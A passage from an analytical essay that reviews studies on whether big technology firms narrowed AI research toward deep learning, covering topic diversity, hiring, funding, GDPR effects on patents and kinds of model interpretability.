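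The researchers used a topic model to identify what the papers were about. This program groups words by how often they appear in the same abstracts, without being given a list of topics. One group included "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", and another included "revenue", "ads" and "click". The program found 750 topics, of which the researchers discarded 193 as too general or too hard to interpret. The program also estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic.

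The study used three measures of diversity:

- Balance is how evenly papers are distributed among topics.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, however many papers each one has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. It is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

Two topics are close together if they often occur in the same papers. If pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, then

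Rao-Stirling diversity = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of topics, counting each pair in both orders

Suppose a field has only three topics: image recognition, translation and theorem proving. The distance between the first two is 0.2, and theorem proving is 0.9 from each. In the first year, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, so the sum is 2 × (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.35. In the second year, image recognition rises to 50% and theorem proving falls to 10%.

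| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 40% | 50% |
| Translation | 40% | 40% |
| Theorem proving | 20% | 10% |
| Balance (chance that two random papers differ in topic) | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Weitzman diversity | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Rao-Stirling diversity falls the most because the shrinking topic was the unusual one. Weitzman diversity doesn't change because all three topics still exist. Its calculation links the two closest topics (0.2) and then joins the third to them (0.9).

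Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity depend on each topic's share of papers, not the number of papers. If the field in the example grew tenfold between the two years, the number of papers on theorem proving would rise fivefold even as Rao-Stirling diversity fell by almost a third. This matters for AI because 94% of the papers in the study date from after 2012. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may understate the range of ideas that a growing community explores.

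The measures also track subjects better than methods. If all researchers in the three subjects switched from handwritten rules to deep networks, the shares and balance would stay the same, so the field would keep its thematic diversity even though everyone used the same method.

### A rise and then a plateau

AI research became much more varied after 2012 as measured by balance and Rao-Stirling diversity, but these measures stopped rising in about 2017. Weitzman diversity grew mostly earlier and then levelled off. In one version it rose again in recent years and then dropped in 2020, perhaps because the data cover only part of that year.

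Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis in three ways. They added papers linked to their collection by citations, tried a different topic model, and took an equal number of papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. The equal samples were a useful check because 60% of the original papers date from after 2018, so recent subjects could have dominated the topic model. Diversity still generally rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated or, in some versions, declined.

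This is evidence that the field stopped broadening, which is a weaker finding than narrowing. The timing also fits poorly with the entrenchment version. Between 2013 and 2017, large firms bought start-ups, hired leading researchers and began to set the records on image recognition, yet the variety of topics increased. Researchers were trying deep learning on new subjects, so its spread at first made the field more diverse. If corporate money squeezed out other research, it either did so later or squeezed out methods without reducing the number of subjects.

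The mix of topics changed in the direction that critics describe. Computer vision and language grew quickly, while topics associated with the artificial intelligence category, which leans towards symbolic methods, lost ground. Statistical topics outside deep learning declined slightly from the mid-2010s. But the neural and evolutionary computing category also declined while neural networks were booming, because researchers were developing much of deep learning within vision and language, and those categories grew instead. Category names are therefore an unreliable guide to the methods researchers used.

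Topics also moved closer together. In the study's network, which links topics that occur in the same papers, the average number of steps from one topic to another fell from 5.8 in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020. Subjects sharing a technique would produce this pattern, but so would more collaboration between specialists.

### Company papers and the rest

Companies made up about 10% of the institutions appearing on AI papers, ten times their share in the rest of the collection. The 15 most active companies, led by Google, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Facebook, contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. In the mid-2000s their share was almost 60%, but researchers posted very few AI papers on the site then.

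Klinger and colleagues compared the diversity of 1,000 randomly drawn papers with a company author and 1,000 without one, all from after 2015. They did this 30 times for each of three versions of three diversity measures. The company papers were less diverse on all nine versions.

This is the study's clearest result about companies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being a company. The other papers come from far more institutions, including hospitals, government laboratories and universities in many countries. A thousand papers from a small group of employers would probably cover fewer topics, whatever kind of employers they were. Also, 60% of the company papers have a university co-author, so the two groups overlap.

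Company papers were more likely than other papers to be about recommendation systems, advertising, self-driving vehicles and making programs run well on graphics chips, and less likely to be about medical scans, health care, epidemics, law and ethics. These differences largely follow from what the organisations do. They are weak evidence about methods, because a university team that studies medical scans may well use a deep network.

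The topics that name a method are better evidence. Companies favoured reinforcement learning and recurrent neural networks, an older type of network for language, while universities favoured swarm optimisation, in which many simple candidate solutions search together for a good answer. Companies were also less active in the symbolic and statistical categories overall. This fits the theory of complementary assets, since the firms preferred methods that used their data and machines. However, the study did not compare how interpretable the two groups' methods were, and swarm optimisation is not especially easy to interpret.

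### The regression

A company may look narrow only because it publishes less than a large university. Klinger and colleagues therefore used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. They took the 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers and measured the diversity of each one's work in 2018, 2019 and 2020:

diversity = constant + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(number of papers) + β₃ × year + error

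"Company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation, so β₁ is the difference in diversity between a company and a non-company that published as much in the same year. A negative β₁ means companies' research is less diverse.

They estimated β₁ for each version of each measure, first with the equation above and then with fixed effects, which give every organisation its own constant. Of the 18 estimates, 15 were negative. The table below gives each estimate's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error). By convention, researchers treat a t-value above 1.96 or below −1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance.

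| Measure | Fixed effects | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | No | −0.99 | −1.79 | −1.67 |
| Balance | Yes | −0.80 | −1.33 | −2.25 |
| Weitzman | No | 0.69 | −0.15 | −4.41 |
| Weitzman | Yes | 0.89 | 0.43 | −2.84 |
| Rao-Stirling | No | −1.28 | −0.32 | −3.66 |
| Rao-Stirling | Yes | −0.69 | −0.28 | −2.22 |

Only five of the 18 pass the threshold, and all five use the third version of a measure. The third versions differ from the others in technical details. For example, the third version of Rao-Stirling diversity assigns each paper entirely to its main topic instead of dividing it among several. The first two versions show no reliable difference between companies and other organisations.

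The paper makes the evidence look stronger than this. It marks every company estimate with at least one star, meaning a p-value below 0.1, including an estimate with a t-value of −0.15. A t-value at least that far from zero would occur about 88% of the time if companies and other organisations did not differ. The paper also states that the effect gains significance with fixed effects. The estimates get larger, but for balance and Rao-Stirling diversity the t-values move closer to zero in five of the six comparisons.

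A more basic problem is that, with fixed effects, the data can't determine the company effect without some further assumption. Google was a company in all three years and Stanford was not, so the company term never changes within an organisation. Suppose Google and Microsoft both score 3 points below the average. The model could set the company effect to −3 and both firms' constants to zero, or the company effect to zero and both constants to −3, and fit the data equally well. The nine estimates with fixed effects therefore deserve little weight.

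Most of the organisations' individual constants are very uncertain. The narrowest group included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Smaller universities outside the United States tended to be more varied. The four universities in the narrowest group are among the five that collaborate most with companies, so corporate influence could have spread to them. But the most successful groups in any field may concentrate on the same promising problems even without corporate influence.

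The result could also be partly an artefact of the regression, which assumes that an organisation's measured balance rises steadily with the logarithm of its number of papers. Balance can't keep rising indefinitely, because an organisation that publishes enough eventually covers most topics. The regression may therefore predict too much diversity for the largest publishers and make them look narrow.

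### Citations and influence

Companies account for fewer than a fifth of the institutional appearances on AI papers, so they could hardly narrow the field through their own papers alone. They would have to influence what other researchers do. Klinger and colleagues used citations as a rough measure of this influence.

Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, and papers without one received 13.6. The median was one for company papers and zero for the rest. Company papers might get more citations just because they are about popular subjects, so a second regression accounted for the paper's topics as well as publication year and the size of the collaboration. Company papers had about 2.5 times as many citations as comparable papers before topics were included, and about 2.1 times as many afterward.

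Popular subjects therefore explain only a small part of the difference. The rest could reflect better work, better publicity, famous authors or software that other people use. A researcher may cite a company's paper for a convenient programming tool without changing topic, though the tool may make some methods easier to use than others.

Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say that it does not establish causation. They suggest following organisations that begin to work with companies, or researchers who move into industry, to see whether their topics change. They also concede that some diversity may be unhelpful, for instance if academics keep using old methods out of habit or because they lack the skills and equipment for new ones.

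### Counting methods

Koch and Peterson counted methods more directly. They searched about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords connected with five approaches. They then used a statistical program to estimate how quickly papers on each approach were appearing and to find when that rate changed by more than chance would explain.

Papers on deep learning surged in 2013, while publication rates for the other approaches stagnated. Koch and Peterson treat this stagnation as an effective decline because the field was growing exponentially. If a method stays at 500 papers a year while the field grows from 2,000 to 10,000, its share drops from 25% to 5%.

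The sudden change in 2013 is consistent with researchers reacting to AlexNet's victory the year before, and it came too early for most of the firms' investment to have caused it. Researchers kept publishing about the older methods at roughly the same rate, but almost all of the field's growth went to deep learning. This is still a serious loss for the older methods if progress depends on attracting new people, and it is consistent with the entrenchment version. But Koch and Peterson did not divide the counts by employer or funder, so the counts don't show whether researchers with ties to companies switched sooner or more completely than others.

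Earlier shifts in popular methods are a reason for caution about attributing the move away from interpretable methods to large firms. In the same data, decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, support vector machines took over in the middle of the decade, and more elaborate Bayesian models became serious rivals in the 2000s. The field had therefore moved on from its most interpretable statistical methods well before Google or Facebook invested in deep learning. Deep learning's dominance is unusual in its extent and duration.

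Keyword counts also measure what researchers write about, which can differ from what people use. Koch and Peterson note that millions of data scientists and academics still rely on the older tools. A bank that uses a decision tree has little reason to publish a paper about it, and a method may disappear from conferences partly because it already works well enough.

### Which came first

Ahmed and Wahed, in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied who published 171,394 papers at 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. Before 2012, companies contributed to similar shares of the papers at both kinds of conference.

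Their method, generalised synthetic control, finds trends shared by the 47 other conferences and measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012. It uses this to project the number of papers at each AI conference as if the deep-learning breakthrough had not happened. The table shows the difference between the actual numbers and these projections.

| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
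|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The increase for technology firms was small until 2014 but reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. This is large compared with their average of 23 papers a year at each conference across the whole dataset. Large companies outside technology had no clear increase. Most of the new company papers were written jointly with universities, usually those in the top 50.

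Ahmed and Wahed tested the method on cases where it should show no effect. There was no significant effect at software engineering conferences, or when they used 2009 as a false date for the breakthrough. They acknowledge that the method may exaggerate the effect in later years. If a company moves a researcher from databases to AI, it publishes more papers at the AI conferences and fewer at the comparison conferences, and both changes widen the measured gap.

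The gradual increase after 2012 suggests that deep learning's success attracted the companies, not that the companies caused its success. The study does not show whether the companies then kept the field on deep learning, because it measured their participation, not how their arrival affected other people's choice of methods.

The paper provides some evidence about methods by comparing abstracts from one large AI conference between 2012 and 2018. Technology firms used terms such as "convolutional neural network" and "deep learning" more than universities did. Universities ranked 301–500 more often used terms connected with support vector machines, Bayesian methods and the cost of computation.

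Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide to unequal access to computing power. They found that as the best-known AI models used more computation, company papers increased and papers from lower-ranked universities fell slightly. But their measure of computing power is a single yearly value shared by all organisations. Anything else that grew quickly after 2012, such as salaries or public interest in AI, would produce a similar correlation. A direct test would need records of how much computing power each laboratory had.

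If they are right, though, academic research is varied partly because some researchers couldn't afford to train large networks and used support vector machines instead. The concentration of computing power in a few companies would then push poorer universities towards methods that need less of it, including some interpretable ones. Corporate resources would draw those universities into deep learning only if something else outweighed the cost, such as jobs, grants, or reviewers who expect large experiments.

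### People, models and records

Ahmed and Wahed published a further article with Neil Thompson of MIT in *Science* in 2023. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a short notice from MIT's digital economy centre (MIT IDE), quotes the article's conclusion that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives the main figures.

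| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI PhD recruitment | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences (at least one industry co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks (alone or with universities) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Industry also increased its hiring of AI professors from American computer science departments eightfold after 2006. In the life sciences, by comparison, companies hired between 30% and 40% of new PhDs over the period the AI figures cover.

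In 2013, a year after AlexNet, industry had the leading result on only about a quarter of the benchmarks. It came to hold nearly all of the leading results later, as models grew. In 2021, industry's models on the ImageNet benchmark were on average 29 times as large as those from universities.

Industry's share of the largest models rose almost ninefold while its share of papers less than doubled, so paper counts understate its position at the frontier. Universities still took part in most published research, but few could test an idea at the scale of the record-setting models. In recent years, Canada's national computing service could meet only about 20% of academics' demand for graphics chips. An academic with a promising alternative to the usual deep network might show that it works on a small problem but never find out whether it would keep improving at larger scale.

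However, the figures on the largest models don't cover methods that work at a small scale. An interpretable model for medical records, for example, may need so little computing that a university can develop it without a company's help. If such work has declined, the shortage of graphics chips is a poor explanation. Companies' hiring of researchers is more plausible, since a PhD graduate who joins a search company is no longer available to work on medical records.

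### Who paid for the papers

An author's employer is an imperfect guide to corporate influence, because companies also fund research at universities. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for companies among the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences.

The share of papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to about 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding, 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funding, and 39% named no funder. If funders determine which methods researchers use, public agencies and non-profits were in a strong position to support alternatives to deep learning, and bear much of the responsibility if they did not.

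That comparison counts papers, not money, and probably misses much of industry's contribution. Some authors forget to name their funders, and a company may provide computing, data or a model instead of a grant. Papers written entirely by a company's staff may have no outside funder and would then count as unfunded. This helps explain why the 11% for 2020 is much lower than the 38% of conference papers that had an industry co-author that year. The two studies also used somewhat different conferences, since the funding study's database did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest.

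Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. However, type of funding is only weakly correlated with citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and state that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

Papers in all three funding groups cited their own group more than average. Industry-funded papers had the smallest excess, about two percentage points, though the study also describes industry-funded research as insular on this basis. Industry-funded papers cited a slightly narrower range of fields. The ten fields they cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. This is consistent with the finding that company papers are less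 diverse, but a gap of two to five points is modest evidence that industry money narrows what researchers read.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that industry funding fell after 2020 because companies were turning away from conferences, which are slow and demanding, and releasing their work themselves. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies were losing influence. Meta released the report on its language model LLaMA only as a preprint, and OpenAI put its report on GPT-4 on its own website. A count of conference papers would miss both, although they attracted enormous attention.

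Publication records can also misrepresent which topics companies research, because companies choose which results to publish. Klinger and colleagues expect them to hold back mostly applied work. A firm could use decision trees throughout its business but publish only on neural networks, perhaps because those papers help it recruit. Its published work would then look narrower than its research, and this bias would be greatest for the companies whose choices matter most to the argument.

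## Whether funding, hiring and data costs change research direction

Paper counts give weaker evidence than studies that compare people or firms whose data, funding or employer changed with similar ones whose circumstances stayed the same. On this evidence, inventors respond to the cost of data, though only slightly in the one case economists have measured, and large firms recruit heavily among researchers who already use deep learning. Nobody has yet shown that working for a large firm, or hoping to, makes researchers change their methods.

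Most of the studies use a design called difference-in-differences. Suppose a law affects some firms, and their patents on rule-based systems rise from 10 to 14 a year, while patents at similar unaffected firms rise from 10 to 12. The law's estimated effect is 2 patents a year, assuming the affected firms would also have gained 2 without it. If they would have gained more or fewer, the estimate is wrong.

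### A law that made data more expensive

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must specify the purpose in advance. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The law also covers foreign companies that handle Europeans' data, so an American firm with many European customers is more exposed than one that sells only at home.

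Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, used this difference to study AI patent applications filed between 2010 and 2021 from 57 countries and 76 industries. They sorted the applications by how much data the technology needs, then examined how patenting changed after the GDPR among applicants with more exposure to EU markets. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), the study counts deep learning as data-intensive, and rule-based systems, Bayesian methods, transfer learning and synthetic data as data-saving.

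AI patenting as a whole moved substantially towards data-intensive methods over the 2010s. After the GDPR, applicants more exposed to the regulation filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. The blog post *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the paper's estimate of this change as about 1% "in absolute terms". The change came mainly from applicants based in the EU. Their data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and their data-intensive patents fell by 1.5 points. EU firms' total AI patenting fell by 1.1%.

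The best available evidence that data costs influence which AI methods people develop comes from a study that sorts inventions by method. Two of its data-saving categories, rules and Bayesian methods, include much of what deep learning displaced. But the effect is tiny compared with the change that critics of the large firms want to explain. Deep learning grew from a negligible share of AI papers in 2012 to about 30% in 2019, according to *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021).

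The data-saving category also includes a lot of deep learning. In transfer learning, a hospital with 2,000 X-rays can take a network that somebody else trained on millions of photographs and adjust it to X-rays. The hospital needs less data, but the result is still a deep network, and the hospital now depends on whoever trained the original. Developers also often train deep networks, such as TabPFN, on synthetic data, which consists of artificial examples. If most of the extra patents used these methods, the GDPR changed how European firms trained their networks without making the systems easier to interpret.

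The combined figure is also hard to interpret as a test of directed technical change, because it is compatible with an elasticity of substitution between expertise and data either above or below 1. Rule-based systems use expertise in place of data, so their growth when data becomes more expensive suggests an elasticity above 1, as the argument about deep learning requires. Transfer learning gets more out of each scarce example, and the theory predicts that such methods will grow when the elasticity is below 1.

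### Who gained from the law

The GDPR raised the cost of using data but did not transfer data between owners. Frey and colleagues found that the regulation appears to have reinforced the dominance of established companies.

Martin and von Grafenstein describe research that suggests why. When a well-known company had to ask its customers for consent again, the share who agreed to at least some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data with third parties. New companies without customers of their own often depend on such sharing. California's privacy law had a similar effect among companies that make voice-recognition products. Those with large data collections of their own did better after it passed.

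In Europe, established firms strengthened their position while patents shifted towards methods that need less data. If concentration by itself drew research towards methods that need more data, patents would more likely have shifted the other way. The case isn't decisive, because the cost of data changed at the same time and established European companies may be nothing like Google. Still, it suggests that the cost of data and the concentration of its ownership can push research in different directions.

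### How reliable the estimate is

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had modest effects at most, but concluded that it has significantly harmed innovation in Europe. However, they also found serious flaws in several widely discussed studies, including one that tried to measure how much the law raised the cost of data. That study compared the European and American customers of a cloud-computing provider. By 2020 the Europeans were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than the Americans, relative to earlier trends. From the change in the ratio of data to computing, the researchers calculated that the law had made data 20% more expensive.

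Martin and von Grafenstein reject this figure. The law regulates computation on personal data as well as storage, so there is no reason to think it made storage more expensive relative to computation. The largest drop was among manufacturers, who are unlikely to use more personal data than software companies. The reviewers suspect that much of the gap reflects the AI boom in the United States, where investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while investment in Europe stagnated.

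Without a reliable figure for the rise in cost, we can't tell whether a shift of 1.5 points is a strong or weak response. The rise may have been small for some kinds of data. On European news sites, the average number of third-party cookies, which let outside companies track visitors, fell from about 87 to 32 when the law took effect but later rose to 58.

The American boom also complicates the patent study. European firms may have filed fewer deep-learning patents because they had less capital than their American rivals. The best evidence against this explanation would be the same shift among exposed firms outside Europe, but the effect came mainly from firms in Europe. Compliance costs are another possible explanation. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* summarises earlier research by the same group, which found that companies targeting EU markets lost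 8% of their profits but only 2% of their sales. A firm with less profit may cut its most expensive research regardless of what data costs.

Other studies add little about methods. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, Rydfors (2025) compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant shift towards data-saving fields in the first three. A sample of five countries could easily miss an effect of one or two points. A much larger study, described by Northeastern University, covers more than 550,000 AI patents but compares only how many each country obtained.

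### Data from the Chinese police

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies Chinese facial recognition companies, some of which gained access to data that others lacked. A company that wins a police contract often gets to work with the police's surveillance video, and it can use what it learns in products for shops or banks.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared companies that had all won government contracts, because better companies probably win more contracts and comparing winners with losers would be misleading. Every contract brings money and a government customer, but some bring far more data because the police agency can collect more surveillance video, which they measured from the agencies' cameras. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with data-poor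 ones. Agencies with many cameras may also differ in other ways, such as by being more demanding customers, but the design rules out the simplest alternative explanations.

This supports the premise that owning data makes inventions that need a lot of it more profitable. It doesn't show companies choosing between methods, because every company in the sample was already selling facial recognition, which by then relied on deep networks. The extra data led to more products of the same kind. The data also belonged to the state, which could have offered it to a start-up as easily as to an incumbent.

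### Government grants and contracts

Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI*, asked whether public money influenced the course of AI. They collected 114,670 AI patents that the US patent office granted between 1976 and 2019. Government agencies, mostly the armed forces and NASA, owned 929 of these. Another 3,597 acknowledged government support, and the Department of Defense was by far the largest sponsor.

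They measured a patent's importance by how many citation paths pass through it. If three paths lead from earlier patents to an invention and four lead from it to later patents, then 3 × 4 = 12 paths pass through it. This measure can identify important inventions that few later patents cite directly. For example, two patents from Bell Labs and IBM cover hidden Markov models, the statistical technique that displaced rules in speech recognition. The patents had fewer than 200 citations in thirty years but lie on the field's main path.

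Patents with government backing lay on more than three times as many paths as other patents of similar type and date. In a model that separated the two kinds of backing, the number of paths was 57% higher for patents by funded contractors and 634% higher for patents that agencies owned. The advantage was largest early on and faded as the technology matured. Even the largest of these differences is small compared with the typical unexplained difference in the number of paths between patents, which is roughly 1,500-fold.

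Agencies may have backed areas that were going to flourish anyway. To check, Iori and colleagues paired each government-backed patent with another from the same technical class and stage of development, and the government-backed patents still had an advantage. They also used changes in defence research, which presumably follow world politics more than the prospects of AI, to predict which patents would get public money. This second test is much less convincing. Taken literally, its main estimate means that government backing multiplies a patent's paths by more than 10^17, which is implausible in a network with about 3 × 10^19 paths in total. And when they counted ordinary citations instead of paths, government backing generally had a negative effect.

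The study is therefore moderate evidence that public money mattered in AI's early development, and it fits the history of DARPA's speech contests. Iori and colleagues use "direction" to mean the route that later inventions followed. They did not classify patents by their need for data or by how readable the resulting systems were. Their map of speech recognition shows the main routes merging after 2000 into a single route that large technology firms dominate. This resembles entrenchment, but the map only shows who owned the patents on the longest chains, not what would have happened without those firms.

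### Who moves to industry

Hiring is probably the most direct way for a firm to influence a field. Jurowetzki and colleagues tracked 60,701 AI researchers from 2000 to 2020 through the affiliations on their papers. About 8% started in academia and later moved to industry. Google was a leading destination, and at many top universities it hired more than 10% of the researchers who left for a company.

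In any given year, academics who had recently published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to move to industry than those who had not. The difference shrank to 19% after the study accounted for their citations, number of papers and professional connections. Companies thus seem to have wanted highly cited researchers in general, many of whom worked on deep learning. But the 19% figure may be too low, because working on a fashionable method can itself bring citations.

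This finding is about methods, but it concerns people who had chosen deep learning before they moved, so it shows which skills companies wanted but not whether anyone acquired those skills in order to be hired. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) comes closer to answering that question. It studies about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading conference largely about deep learning, between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes referees' scores, even for rejected papers. Acceptance is partly luck for papers near the borderline, so accepted and rejected authors with similar scores and careers make a good comparison.

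Having a conference paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. This gives someone choosing a thesis topic an incentive to work on whatever such a conference accepts. A fuller test would need the same estimate for a conference on, say, logic-based AI. If a paper there had the same effect, firms would be rewarding talent regardless of method.

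*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census Bureau data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The table shows earnings at the top of each sector, in 2015 dollars.

| Earnings of the top 1% | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
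| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | $1,548,000 |

Moves from academia to industry sped up around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer. Young researchers account for much of the rise, and they went mainly to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Academics also earned a growing share of their income from second jobs, and the true share is higher because the data leave out much consulting work. Professors can therefore have financial ties to companies without being counted among those who left. The Becker Friedman Institute, the University of Chicago centre that published the study, says in its summary that universities increasingly face outside offers they cannot match and may have to reconsider how they allocate resources and manage researchers.

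These outside offers began to grow after deep learning succeeded in image recognition, so they can't explain that success. They could help explain why so many people kept working on deep learning. But Akcigit and colleagues defined an AI researcher as someone who publishes mostly in AI or a neighbouring field, so their figures don't show whether an expert in decision trees could earn as much as an expert in neural networks.

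### What researchers do after they move

Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The increase in patents is large in percentage terms because few academics patent at all. The researchers' chance of patenting in a given year rose by 6 percentage points.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six firms with others who took permanent-track university posts. Five years later, the first group's output of AI papers had fallen by about 46% relative to the second group's, and its output of other computer science papers by about 65%. At those rates, a researcher who would otherwise have written four papers of each kind would write about 2.2 on AI and 1.4 on other subjects, raising AI's share from 50% to 61%. More of the group's most highly cited work was also in AI, and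 less was in other areas. This is evidence that a change of employer goes with a change of subject, at least in what people publish. However, the study compares AI with the rest of computer science and would count a paper on interpretable models as AI, so these figures don't show whether researchers moved toward less interpretable methods.

Jurowetzki and colleagues measured the influence of researchers' work instead of its quantity. They matched each researcher who moved to industry with a similar one who stayed, and compared their citation rankings each year. Those who moved gained about 8 percentile points at first, then lost 0.7 points a year, so the advantage would disappear after about eleven years. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a later paper by Jurowetzki and others, reports that work after the move tends to be less novel as well as less influential. The lower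 novelty could mean that firms prefer to extend a method they already use, or that they keep their most original ideas secret.

Neither paper tested whether researchers changed methods. A before-and-after comparison of the kind Klinger and colleagues suggested would be hard to do well, because researchers who stop publishing drop out of the records just when a change of direction might appear.

There is some direct evidence of a company objecting to what its staff wanted to publish. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models, a technology in which Google was investing. Google described her departure as a resignation. The paper appeared anyway, and one case isn't enough to tell how often such disputes occur.

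### Whether hiring entrenched deep learning

Firms could entrench a method through hiring, either by drawing away the people who would have developed alternatives or by attracting newcomers to the method they favour.

There is little sign that companies changed the mix of methods in universities by hiring researchers away. Companies recruited disproportionately from deep learning, which should have left universities with relatively more people working on other methods. Yet Jurowetzki and colleagues found that although companies at first devoted a larger share of their papers to deep learning, universities seemed to have caught up by 2020. The people who filled the vacancies, or at least accounted for the growth, also used deep learning. Another version of the removal argument doesn't depend on which methods researchers use. In the working paper *Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation*, Shaolong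 Wu and Zefan Qian argue that dominant firms sometimes hire leading researchers mainly to keep them from rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch ’Em All* is sceptical, and treats the argument as an example of economists using monopoly to explain what they don't understand. The rise in highly cited AI papers after people join large firms also suggests that many of them are far from idle. Even if hoarding is common, the rivals who lose out may well be other deep-learning companies.

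The second way is more plausible. A student can see that one accepted paper noticeably improves the chance of a job at a large firm, and that the best-paid people in industry earn about five times as much as the best-paid academics. Incentives of this size could keep a field on one method even if another became equally promising. But a student who cared only about doing good research also had strong reasons to choose deep learning in those years, and the hiring studies can't be used to separate the two motives. It would help to compare the methods that the next students took up in departments that lost staff to industry and in similar departments that did not.

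## Whether deep learning is less interpretable than what it displaced

The leading image and speech systems just before 2012, which deep networks replaced, were already too large for anyone to follow as a whole, unlike short decision trees, which are much easier to understand than deep networks. The change did make individual parts harder to interpret, because in many older systems each part had a meaning that its designer could state, whereas a single weight in a deep network usually has none.

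### Kinds of understanding

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Under the strictest definition, simulatability, a model is interpretable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and step has a meaning someone can put into words. For example, one question in a medical decision tree might be whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Parts with clear meanings can still mislead, as in a simple model of flu risk where the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

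An after-the-fact explanation accounts for a single output but may not describe how the model produced it. One common kind highlights the pixels that most affected an image network's answer. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky in which the highlighting for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the highlighting for "transverse flute", so a viewer learns which pixels mattered but not how the network used them. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this after-the-fact sense, since they can give reasons for a decision but can't describe what their brains did.

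In mechanistic interpretability, researchers propose that a part of a trained network does a particular job, then remove or alter that part and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

The table below applies these four tests to five models. The tree is four questions deep, and the ensemble adds up the outputs of a thousand such trees. The kernel support vector machine has a curved boundary, and its kernel is the formula that measures how similar two examples are.

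| Model | Can a person follow all of it? | Do its parts have clear meanings? | Can one output be explained afterwards? | Can researchers recover its mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes, exactly | It is already visible |
| Thousands of rules | No | Yes, rule by rule | Yes, by listing the rules that fired | The rules are visible, but their interactions need testing |
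| Kernel support vector machine | No | Hardly | Approximately | The formula is known but hard to summarise |
| Thousand boosted trees | No | Each tree, but not the sum | Approximately | The trees are visible but hard to summarise |
| Large language model | No | Mostly not | Unreliably | In part, for some behaviours |

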